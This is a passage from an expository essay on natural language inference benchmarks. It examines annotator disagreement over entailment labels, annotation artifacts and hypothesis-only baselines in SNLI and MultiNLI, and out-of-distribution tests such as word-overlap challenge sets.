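The chain fails even though every step in the proof is certain. This differs from the familiar problem of small doubts adding up over a chain of likely steps.

Adding text can also destroy a textual entailment, which never happens in logic. "Bill is so responsible" entails that Bill is responsible. But after "Bill was late because he once again forgot to set his alarm", the same sentence is sarcastic and no longer entails that he is responsible.

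For the benchmarks, the most important difference is that Manning's standard is what readers would infer, while Korman's is what they would be justified in inferring. SNLI's gold labels are majority votes, so they measure what readers would infer. The two usually coincide, but if three of five workers misread a sentence, the gold label is correct or nearly correct by Manning's standard and wrong by Korman's. A model that matched every gold label would reproduce these mistakes.

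Neither definition covers contradiction. The obvious way to extend them is to say that a premise contradicts a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer, or would be justified in inferring, that the hypothesis is false. That inference depends on whether the two sentences are about the same thing.

### One boat or two

A sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. Otherwise both can be true, and the pair is neutral. Bowman and colleagues therefore tied each SNLI pair to a single photo.

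The shared photo in effect replaces "every possible situation" in the logical definitions with "every scene that the premise could describe". Entailment then means that the hypothesis fits all those scenes, and contradiction means that it fits none of them. This makes many more pairs contradictions. Two dogs could run through a field while some pets sit on a couch, but the pair counts as a contradiction because the workers had to treat the dogs and the pets as the same animals.

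A shared photo doesn't fully solve the problem, because one photo can show two women. The problem also appears in the SICK corpus, a set of 9,927 pairs made from simplified picture captions. Five crowd workers judged each pair in both directions. Contradiction should be symmetric, but Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022) report in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* that many pairs had the label contradiction in only one direction. They trace most of these cases to indefinite articles. "A woman" in the second sentence may or may not be the woman in the first, and the workers had no instructions on how to decide.

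Kalouli and colleagues adopted a rule, which they call a compromise, that the two sentences should be assumed to be about the same people and events wherever possible. Under this rule, "A woman is walking" and "A man is walking" contradict each other. "A woman is walking" and "A woman is dancing" are neutral, because one can walk during a dance, while "The man is fasting" and "The man is eating" are a contradiction. Other rules would be just as defensible and would give different labels. A model that predicts the contradiction label well has therefore learned a convention about reference along with whatever it has learned about incompatibility. If it applied this convention to two news reports about different boats, it would label compatible statements as contradictions.

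### How much people disagree

If annotators all applied the same relation when choosing labels, their disagreements would come mostly from carelessness, and asking more people would resolve them. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by taking 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and the second RTE challenge, and having 50 people judge each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and a few unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgments each.

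They reasoned that careless errors should scatter around one true value in a bell curve. For each pair, they set ten judgments aside and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten judgments. A single curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of pairs, the second model found a substantial second cluster of opinion, and these extra clusters generally helped to predict the unseen judgments. For instance, raters split over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully, and over whether someone who "confesses that" something happened must be telling the truth.

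In a further experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they had more context. Raters saw two words, two sentences, or a paragraph followed by a sentence, and the average variance of their ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which may explain part of the increase, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat the result as exploratory.

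Another of their results bears directly on premise 1. They converted the slider positions into labels and compared each pair's new majority label with its original label. They also fine-tuned BERT on each dataset, leaving out the 100 pairs, and then had it label them.

| Dataset | New human majority matches original label (%) | BERT matches original label (%) | BERT matches new human majority (%) |
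| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 79 | 89 | 83 |
| MultiNLI | 71 | 82 | 69 |
| RTE-2 | 69 | 46 | 47 |

On SNLI and MultiNLI, BERT predicted the original labels better than dozens of people did. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who used a slider and never chose a label, and it covered only 100 pairs per dataset. The pairs also came from the training portions, where most labels reflect only the author's intention. Still, the result is hard to explain if the labels simply record what any competent reader would infer. BERT had been trained on hundreds of thousands of labels from the same pool of workers, and it had probably learned something about how those workers used them.

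In 2020 Nie, Zhou and Bansal published ChaosNLI, which shows such splits in much finer detail because it has 100 labels for each item. Choi (2026) reproduces an example in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain*. The premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis is "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful." Of 100 people, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. By strict logic the answer is neutral. Those who chose entailment may have taken "can be" to suggest "but not always", while those who chose contradiction may have noticed mainly that one sentence is positive about the offices and the other negative.

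For ChaosNLI, Nie, Zhou and Bansal chose SNLI and MultiNLI items on which only three of the original five labels agreed, so these items are more contested than most. The 1,514 SNLI items make up about 15% of that corpus's development set, and the 1,599 MultiNLI items about 16% of the matched one. Kalouli and colleagues cite a finding that the majority label changes for 30% of SNLI examples when 100 people vote instead of five. If that is the rate among the contested items, their changed labels would affect fewer than 5% of all items in SNLI's development set. Some items with four or five matching votes might change too, but presumably far fewer.

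### Experts and the SICK corpus

Perhaps untrained workers disagree because nobody told them which relation to judge. Kalouli and colleagues, who include linguists, a philosopher and a mathematician, relabeled SICK to find out. They first ran five logic-based programs on the corpus and kept an original label if enough of the programs agreed with it. They labeled the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand over two years.

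The team started with detailed guidelines and one label per pair, but gave this up because too many pairs had two good answers. Suppose the premise is that a group of people is on a beach, and the hypothesis is that they are near the sea. A strict judge would choose neutral, since lakes have beaches too, but an ordinary person would probably choose entailment. So the team allowed two labels, one for logic and one for common sense.

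The two labels differed on only 307 of the 3,138 pairs. That is 3% of the whole corpus if the labels coincide on all the pairs that the programs settled, as Kalouli and colleagues assume. The share may be higher in other corpora, because SICK's creators deliberately removed difficult constructions. But where it is near 3%, a model could always follow common sense and still score about 97% on a test of strict logic. Overall accuracy on such a corpus is therefore weak evidence of which relation a model has learned.

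Changes from the original labels were more common. Kalouli and colleagues put them at about 9% of the corpus, but their printed counts give 11% for the logical labels, even without the ungrammatical and absurd pairs. About two-thirds of these changes, 699 pairs, were from neutral to contradiction. For example, the crowd labeled "walking on the beach" and "sitting on the beach" neutral for the same group of people, while the experts labeled the pair a contradiction. Most of these changes probably come from the experts' rule that both sentences describe the same people at the same moment, which the crowd did not have.

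Even the experts' logical labels are not purely logical, because they incorporate this rule. The experts also did not fully agree on them. Fleiss' kappa was 0.635 on the pairs they labeled by hand, about the same as the crowd's agreement on neutral items in SNLI, though the hand-labeled pairs were the harder ones in the corpus.

### Whether logical words cause the disagreement

Another possibility is that everyone tries to judge logical entailment and some people make mistakes. If so, mistakes should be most frequent where the logic is hard. Sentences with words like "not", "every", "few" and "most" are a good test because these words affect *monotonicity*, which determines whether replacing a word with a more general one preserves truth. "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" does not entail "No animals bark".

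Choi used a program to search the hypotheses of 3,113 ChaosNLI items for words that reverse or block the ordinary direction of inference. Choi measured disagreement by *entropy*, which is 0 when all 100 people choose the same label and about 1.58 when they split evenly among the three. Hypotheses with these words attracted more disagreement. One of them had higher entropy than a randomly chosen ordinary hypothesis about 64% of the time. But these features explained only 3 to 5% of the variation between items, and errors by the program could account for much of the difference.

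Even this small effect may come from the way Nie, Zhou and Bansal selected the items. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (Choi, 2026) repeated the analysis on the full SNLI and MultiNLI development sets, using the original five labels. Annotators agreed slightly *more* on hypotheses with such words, and all the differences were tiny. The program detects only certain words and can miss subtler structure. Still, the two studies make it unlikely that most disagreement comes from mistakes about the logic of "not" and "every". Choi suggests that crowd workers may not reason about this kind of logic at all when they judge ordinary sentences.

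### Noise, ambiguity or several relations

Annotators can disagree for three reasons, which affect premise 1 differently. First, the disagreement may be noise, in which case there is a single relation and some labels are wrong. Second, a sentence may be ambiguous, so people may apply the same relation to different readings. "A person is folding a sheet" entails that the person is folding a piece of paper if the sheet is paper, but not if it is a bedsheet. Third, people may understand both sentences in the same way and still disagree because they have different standards for what follows. The beach pair is probably an example of this, since everyone knows what a beach is and most people know that some beaches are on lakes. Only the third reason means that the labels mix several relations.

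Some of the disagreement is noise. The 2024 dataset VariErr covers 500 of the MultiNLI items in ChaosNLI, and annotators checked its first-round labels in a second round. In Choi's analysis, 333 items had more than one label after the first round. Annotators found at least one mistaken label on 117 of these (35%), and they accepted all the labels on the other 65%. These items were contested to begin with, so the share of real disagreement would be much lower in the benchmark as a whole.

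Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's clusters can't separate ambiguity from differing standards, since both would produce two groups of raters. A better test is whether the same people are strict every time. If someone who says "neutral" about the beach also says "neutral" about whether cutting a tomato means slicing it, that person is probably applying a stricter standard. Kalouli and colleagues report a similar pattern in their own small, earlier experiments, where annotators often took opposite perspectives but each was coherent.

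The SICK results also suggest that many of the crowd's labels followed a pattern. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the crowd's labels, matched 90.5% of the crowd's labels in the test set. On the 575 test pairs where the experts' logical label is different, the published accuracies imply that it gave the crowd's label about three-quarters of the time. A model could not predict random mistakes on new pairs that well. Most of these pairs were originally labeled neutral, so a tendency to answer "neutral" may explain much of this agreement. We would also expect the agreement if the crowd had a looser rule about when two sentences describe the same event.

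The evidence suggests that people agree on most pairs, and that every reasonable standard gives those pairs the same label. A minority of pairs, perhaps a fifth in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's sample, seem to have no single correct label, at least partly because people are not all judging the same relation.

### The case for a looser construct

A defender of the benchmarks can accept nearly all of this. The benchmarks were never meant to test logical entailment, and a concept can be legitimate without a clear boundary. People understand the word "tall" even though it has borderline cases. Someone who reads that most of the passengers survived and sees no reason to think that anyone died has missed something the sentence conveys, even though it doesn't logically entail a death. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski hold that language technology should aim at the inferences people make in daily life, however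 ad hoc the process behind them.

If we accept this reply, a high score could show only a grasp of textual entailment, which depends on who the readers are. Kalouli and colleagues point out that "A team is playing football" entails "A team is playing soccer" in Europe but not in the United States. For SNLI, the relevant group is a few thousand Mechanical Turk workers who were paid to describe photos.

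The looser relation is also harder to test. If a model labels every step in a chain of sentences as entailment, but not the pair formed by the first and last sentences, it has made a mistake about logical entailment but may not have made one under Korman's definition.

Researchers disagree about how to repair the labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want models to predict the whole distribution of human judgments instead of one label. BERT's probabilities matched those distributions poorly, but that result does not show how well newer language models do. Kalouli and colleagues reply that a distribution does not show why annotators split. If half of the annotators think that a man who is painting is also drawing, the 50% figure does not show whether they disagree about the facts or about how strict to be. Kalouli and colleagues' two labels record this difference, but annotation takes an estimated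 one and a half times as long.

Having two labels for each pair also lets us test whether a model can tell the relations apart. On the 149 SICK test pairs where logic and common sense give different answers, RoBERTa trained on the logical labels matched 49.8% of the logical labels and 38.1% of the common-sense ones. When trained on the common-sense labels, it matched 35.5% of the logical labels and 49.5% of the common-sense ones. Each time, it matched more of the labels it was trained on but still got about half of the pairs wrong. The two relations differ on only about 3% of the corpus, so the model had very few examples from which to learn the difference.

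## Spurious cues and how much of the score they explain

According to premise 2 of the argument, a model reached its score by tracking what the labels stand for. The main rival explanation is that it learned spurious cues, features that predict the label in a dataset but do not make it correct. In SNLI and MultiNLI, most of the known cues are annotation artifacts, patterns that workers introduced when they wrote one sentence for each of the three labels in response to a given premise sentence.

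### Where the cues come from

Gururangan and colleagues found signs that workers often used an easy method for each kind of sentence. To write something definitely true, they made the caption vaguer. A dog became an "animal", a guitar became an "instrument", and an exact number became "some" or "at least". To write something that might be true, they added a detail that the caption left out, such as a purpose, a cause or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". To write something false, they used words like "nobody" and "no", or said that the people in the photo were sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. The word "cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

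The instructions may have encouraged these habits. In their example about the two running dogs, the true sentence used the words "animals" and "outdoors", and the sentence that might be true gave a purpose, "to catch a stick". Those two words and statements of purpose all became typical of their labels in the data.

The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. In SNLI, about 60% of entailed hypotheses have at most seven tokens (words or punctuation marks), while the median neutral hypothesis has nine. Entailed hypotheses are often shorter because workers wrote many of them by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

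A single word in the hypothesis can predict the label. Poliak and colleagues report that "sleeping" occurs 108 times in SNLI hypotheses, and 88% of those occurrences, about 95, are in contradictions. If the word were unrelated to the label, only about 36 would be. A program that labels every hypothesis containing "sleeping" a contradiction would therefore be right about 95 times out of 108 without using the premise.

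A single rule like this applies to few examples, so a classifier needs many of them to score well. Gururangan and colleagues found that "sleeping" appears in only 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, and the other words most strongly associated with contradiction are even rarer.

### Predicting labels without the premise

A *hypothesis-only baseline* is a classifier trained on hypotheses and labels alone, then tested on new hypotheses. Its accuracy measures how well all the cues in the hypotheses together predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that uses only single words and pairs of neighboring words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, 53.9% on matched MultiNLI and 52.3% on mismatched MultiNLI. Always choosing the most frequent label gives 34% to 35%.

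Masatoshi Tsuchiya independently ran the same kind of test in 2018, with similar results. Poliak and colleagues ran it on ten datasets with a neural network. The table gives accuracy on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where they used the matched development set. The last column shows the best published result in 2018 for a model that saw both sentences.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only (%) | Most frequent label (%) | Both sentences (%) |
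| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to order | 69.0 | 34.3 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them to order | 55.5 | 35.5 | 80.6 |
| SPR | Templates such as "X was sentient" | 86.6 | 65.4 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | School science questions and answers | 66.6 | 60.0 | 77.3 |
| JOCI | Computer-generated sentences | 62.6 | 57.3 | none |
| FN+ | Premises with a word replaced | 61.1 | 57.5 | 80.5 |
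| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| SICK | Captions that rules had altered | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| DPR | Premises with a pronoun replaced | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| MPE | Simplified captions | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |

The baseline beat the most frequent label on six of the ten datasets. Its largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two whose hypotheses people wrote specifically for the task. It was right twice as often as the most frequent label on SNLI, and more than one and a half times as often on MultiNLI. On SPR it even beat the best published model, but part of that success came from general knowledge and not a quirk of the data. Some SPR hypotheses, for instance, are about whether the participants in an event were sentient. The baseline correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected the same claim about a campaign, which anyone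 who knows what experts and campaigns are could do without a premise.

In FN+, bad grammar is a cue to the label. Replacing a word to create a hypothesis often made it ungrammatical, and ungrammatical hypotheses were usually labeled "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues checked 100 sentences that the classifier had labeled correctly. Of the 50 labeled entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the 50 labeled not entailed.

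Stronger classifiers have not raised hypothesis-only accuracy on SNLI by much. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, got 70.1% with BERT. Accuracy has risen more on MultiNLI, where Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, got 61.7% with a version of T5 trained without premises.

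### The hard subset

A full model may get an item right for a different reason than a hypothesis-only classifier does, so we can't conclude that 67 of a model's 90 points come from cues. Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into *easy* items, which fastText had labeled correctly without the premise, and *hard* items, which it had not. They then tested three models that were strong at the time, all older than BERT and trained normally on both sentences.

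| Model | SNLI, all (%) | SNLI, easy (%) | SNLI, hard (%) | MultiNLI matched, all (%) | MultiNLI matched, easy (%) | MultiNLI matched, hard (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

The hard items make up a third of SNLI but account for about two-thirds of DIIN's errors. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models "rely heavily" on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress.

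The same figures are also evidence that models don't rely only on these cues. fastText misclassifies every hard item, so a model that followed exactly the same cues would score 0% on them, and random guessing would score about 33%. DIIN scored 72.7%, so it must have used something else, most likely the premise.

The gap between easy and hard items may also exaggerate the role of cues. A pair with a mistaken gold label will usually end up in the hard subset, because the wording of its hypothesis fits the correct label instead. Pairs that annotators disagree on may also end up there. Testing people on both subsets would help settle how much harder the hard items are, but Gururangan and colleagues tested only models.

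Deleting the easy items from the training data can create new spurious cues. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a cue for neutral and entailment instead. Deletion also removes valid inferences that a model should learn, such as the one from "dog" to "animal".

### When a correlation is spurious

Lists of suspicious words don't establish how strong a correlation must be to count as an artifact. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a strict standard by which every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. They think language understanding should be tested with such tasks, because people work out what a sentence means from how its words combine.

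They then measure how far a word departs from the standard with an ordinary test of proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, and p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a particular label. p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label, which is 1/3 for SNLI's three labels. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is the observed deviation as a multiple of that size.

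For "sleeping", with 108 occurrences and a share of 0.88, the numerator is 0.88 − 0.333 = 0.547 and the denominator is √(0.222 / 108) = 0.045, so z is about 12. Gardner and colleagues tested some 28,000 words, so to avoid false alarms they set a very strict threshold, a z of about 5. "Sleeping" is well above that, but "opposing", which occurs five times in Poliak and colleagues' list and always in entailments, has too few occurrences to pass, with a z of only about 3.2. A word with 10,000 occurrences passes once a single label accounts for about 36% of them.

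The test therefore picks up slight biases in common words that earlier studies had missed. The two words with the highest z for neutral are "for" and "to", which fits annotators' habit of adding purposes. For entailment, the top word is "there", as in "There are animals outdoors".

Gardner and colleagues also explain why collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. Suppose that a word would naturally occur equally often with two labels, but people discard half of the examples that pair it with the less expected label. Out of 100 occurrences, 50 have the expected label and 25 of the other 50 remain, so the expected label's share is two-thirds. In general, the share is 1/(2 − r), where r is the fraction that people discard. This share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset has the same bias, although the bias is easier to detect.

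Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this standard is too strict to pick out the correlations that matter. His example is a set of restaurant reviews in which both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive opinion of the food. The opinion stays positive if we change "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing", but not if we change it to "the pizza was greasy". "Amazing" predicts a positive opinion because of what the word means, while "pizza" does so only because these reviewers like pizza, which another group might not.

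Eisenstein would call only the first correlation spurious in a sense that should worry anyone. He also shows that real text could rarely meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. In his simplified model, individual words carry no information about the opinion only if reviewers negate their adjectives exactly half the time in both positive and negative reviews. Nobody writes that way, so almost every word correlates with some label, and researchers need some knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are harmful.

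The objection has some force for NLI. If the premise is that two dogs are running, the word "sleeping" makes "The dogs are sleeping" false, and replacing it with "moving" changes the label to entailment. The word is relevant, and the mistake is to predict the label from it without checking the premise. Adding "not" to a hypothesis also often changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like these, which predict the label too strongly but also help to determine it, are more common in language tasks than irrelevant features. Making a model ignore words like "sleeping" and "not" altogether would create new errors.

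But Eisenstein's objection does not justify relying on the word "not" to predict contradiction. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. Whatever we call this association, a model that depends on it will make mistakes on the more natural text.

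### Training on damaged sentences

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, looked for cues in both sentences at once. They deleted entire word classes from MultiNLI, reasoning that if a model can still predict the labels of sentences that hardly make sense, the data must contain cues. Without nouns, for example, "The third plant was a different type from the first two" becomes "The third was a different from the first two".

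They fine-tuned BERT on intact or damaged pairs and tested it on intact or damaged ones. With intact data throughout, it scored 83.7%.

| Change to the data | Damaged training, intact test (%) | Intact training, damaged test (%) | Both damaged (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No nouns | 80.7 | 69.8 | 73.4 |
| No verbs | 81.4 | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| No adverbs | 80.2 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Only nouns and verbs left | 71.1 | 52.9 | 61.3 |

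BERT lost only three points when trained on sentence pairs with all nouns removed. A 2022 follow-up, *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, found a smaller loss on MultiNLI, 2.2 points. Removing nouns lowered the score by 24 points on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, so it does hurt performance when a task depends on the nouns.

The 80.7% figure is weak evidence of cues in MultiNLI, although Talman and colleagues take their results as evidence of them. BERT had already learned a great deal about nouns in pretraining, so it could have learned from the damaged pairs how premises and hypotheses relate, then applied this to nouns when they reappeared in the test. Talman and colleagues mention that skills from pretraining may have helped.

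BERT's score of 73.4% with damaged training and test data is more telling, since it never saw a noun from MultiNLI. But the remaining words can still support a real inference. A person who reads that two of something died and "the third" survived could make a fair guess about "The third was a different from the first two". Talman and colleagues assume that such sentences make very little sense to people, but they did not ask anyone to label them. If people could label 70% of noun-free pairs correctly, BERT's score would not be suspicious.

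The result for adverbs may be more informative about cues. MultiNLI contains 4.5 times as many nouns as adverbs, yet leaving adverbs out of the training data hurt the model slightly more than leaving out nouns. Programs that sort words into classes usually count "not" and "never" as adverbs, so the model probably lost most of its information about negation. Negation is both a cue and an essential part of meaning, and this experiment can't separate the two.

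### Whether models with the premise use the cues

A hypothesis-only classifier's success does not show how a model works when it also has the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training a model to teaching a person with examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if we hide the information that the task requires, but may well learn the task properly if we show everything.

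They tested this with RoBERTa fine-tuned on SNLI, which scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with only the hypothesis. First they chose test pairs that a model could get right through cues, because either the hypothesis-only version or a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases in both sentences had labeled them correctly. Then they rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis and all its cues unchanged. In one pair, the original premise described a little girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the new premise she rides the ox through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

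The simple word-counting classifier gave the new, correct label on only 16% of the 300 edited pairs, far below chance, which confirms that the surface cues pointed to the wrong answers. RoBERTa got about 73% right, so models like it clearly use the premise.

They do not always use it well. The results for the six kinds of change, with 50 pairs each, were:

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy (%) |
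| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42 |

Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was lower in the last row. Hypotheses that workers wrote as neutral tend to contain an extra detail, such as a purpose. When the new premise confirmed that detail, RoBERTa usually failed to answer "entailment". It may have learned to label hypotheses with such details as neutral regardless of the premise. These pairs may also be harder, because the premise has to support every part of a longer sentence.

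Elazar and colleagues used a cruder test that needs no rewriting. They took pairs that a model had labeled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from a random other pair. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the model's answer should change to neutral. They excluded SNLI because its captions are so alike that a random premise is often relevant to the hypothesis. Models fine-tuned on RTE changed their answer 97% to 100% of the time, but models fine-tuned on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time. RoBERTa-large, for example, still labeled about 30% of these unrelated pairs entailment or contradiction.

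This is fairly direct evidence that models trained on MultiNLI often answer from the hypothesis. But MultiNLI contains few if any pairs of unrelated sentences, so the models had few or no examples from which to learn how to label them. When Elazar and colleagues added such pairs to the training data with the label "neutral", one T5 model improved from 71.5% to 99.7% on the swapped pairs, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have stopped relying on the hypothesis, or it may have learned to answer "neutral" whenever the two sentences share no words. Elazar and colleagues warn that a model can pass their test through word overlap alone.

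Prompted models can have the same weakness. GPT-3 changed its answer on 92.9% of the swapped MultiNLI pairs when the prompt had no solved examples, but on only 62.0% when it had nine. Its ordinary accuracy rose with the added examples. A few examples may therefore be enough to teach a model a dataset's patterns, although Elazar and colleagues also consider it possible that GPT-3 had memorized MultiNLI.

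To test the influence of single words, Gardner and colleagues gave ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT fine-tuned on SNLI, one word and an empty second sentence. Words that the z test had linked to entailment raised the model's probability for that label by an average of 14.7 points more than the words with the weakest link did. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. These results show that the model associates certain words with certain labels, but not how it treats those words in a full sentence pair, because, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, models behave unpredictably on input so unlike their training data.

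On SNLI, RoBERTa was right on 91% of ordinary pairs and 73% of the edited pairs, whose cues suggested the wrong label. It would presumably score somewhere in between on pairs with no cues. If the edited pairs are otherwise about as hard as ordinary ones, cues add fewer than 20 points to its accuracy, and perhaps only half that. This is much less than the 70% that a hypothesis-only classifier scores, but enough to account for most of the progress between the models of 2016 and today's. That rough estimate depends on 300 pairs and one model, and the results with swapped premises suggest that the share could be larger for MultiNLI.

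### Cues that the baseline misses

A dataset can contain spurious cues even if a hypothesis-only baseline fails on it, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber show. They altered SNLI so that every hypothesis appeared three times, once with each label, and replaced each premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier can only guess on this dataset, but a model that is also given the premise gets 100% by reading the label there.

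A premise-only classifier would expose that trick, so a second version hides the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence. A in the premise and B in the hypothesis means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. Neither code word reveals the label by itself, so premise-only and hypothesis-only classifiers both fail. A model given both sentences can still score 100% without understanding them.

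They also found a milder case in the real SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. With that noun, BERT solved 15% of the items that had been too hard for the hypothesis-only version. In one of them, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." BERT correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in captions with cameras tend to be smiling. A person might make the same guess, but it would be based on what photographs usually show and not on an inference from the premise.

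A "hard" item is only one that a particular classifier could not label correctly from the hypothesis alone, and it may still contain other cues. On SICK, for example, Poliak and colleagues' baseline did no better than always choosing the most frequent label, yet Gururangan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that negation and word overlap are highly predictive of SICK's labels. Models could use such cues to do well on hard subsets too, which weakens the case that DIIN's 72.7% came from understanding the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger's edited pairs are less open to this doubt because their word-counting classifier saw both sentences and still did very badly, though it would not have detected subtler patterns.

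### Cues in hypotheses written by language models

If cues came only from hurried workers, a better source of hypotheses would remove them. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. When they checked 300 pairs from each source, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's own, but only 83.7% of Mistral's.

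The cues in the model-written hypotheses were stronger than those in SNLI. "Swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. The models' hypotheses also shared many patterns with those of SNLI's crowd workers, such as general words for entailment, added motives for neutral and negation for contradiction. A simple classifier given only ten words could label more than 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly, while on SNLI a ten-word classifier was hardly better than always choosing the most frequent label.

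They trained a hypothesis-only BERT on each dataset and tested it on all four. An earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), lists the accuracies:

| Trained on hypotheses from | Tested on SNLI (%) | Tested on Llama 2 (%) | Tested on Mistral (%) | Tested on GPT-4 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
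| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

Cues learned from one source also help with the others. The classifier trained on hypotheses by SNLI's workers did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on new ones by the workers (72%), possibly because the same cues appear more consistently in GPT-4's writing. A model could therefore train on one of these datasets and do well on another partly because of cues that the two share.

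Copying from SNLI is an unlikely explanation, because the language models' hypotheses had few words in common with the workers' hypotheses for the same captions. The shared instructions are a more likely one, since "there" and "couch", both from the sample answers, became strong cues in some of the new datasets. But Proebsting and Poliak tried only one prompt, and the models saw one caption at a time, so they could not follow the advice given to workers not to reuse sentences. A prompt that asked for variety might produce fewer cues.

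Researchers still use language models to write NLI items. For their 2026 tests, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wanted pairs that no model could have memorized, so they took new sentences from Wikipedia. They then had Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 write a hypothesis for each label, in one of two styles following MultiNLI's instructions. This avoids memorization, but items written to fit a given label may well contain the same kinds of cues.

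## Results on challenge sets and other datasets

Premise 3 of the argument says that the rule a model learned holds beyond the benchmark. Researchers check this with *out-of-distribution tests*, whose items differ systematically from the training items. They have built these tests in three main ways:

- They write items on which a suspected cue gives the wrong answer. Such a test is called a *challenge set*.
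- They train a model on one dataset and test it on another.
- They take an existing item and change a few words.

Most of the best-known results date from 2018 to 2020 and concern models fine-tuned on SNLI or MultiNLI, from ESIM to BERT and RoBERTa.

### Three heuristics about word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models label a hypothesis as entailed when its words also appear in the premise. They described three versions of this shortcut, which they called heuristics.

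| Heuristic | What it treats as entailed | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made only of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken string of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

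The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap.

A model trained on MultiNLI is rarely penalized for using these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues count 2,419 training pairs whose hypothesis is made entirely of words from the premise, and 2,158 of them (89%) are entailments. The other 261 are the only counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic among some 393,000 training pairs, or about one in 1,500. The subsequence and constituent heuristics are each right about 95% of the time when they apply.

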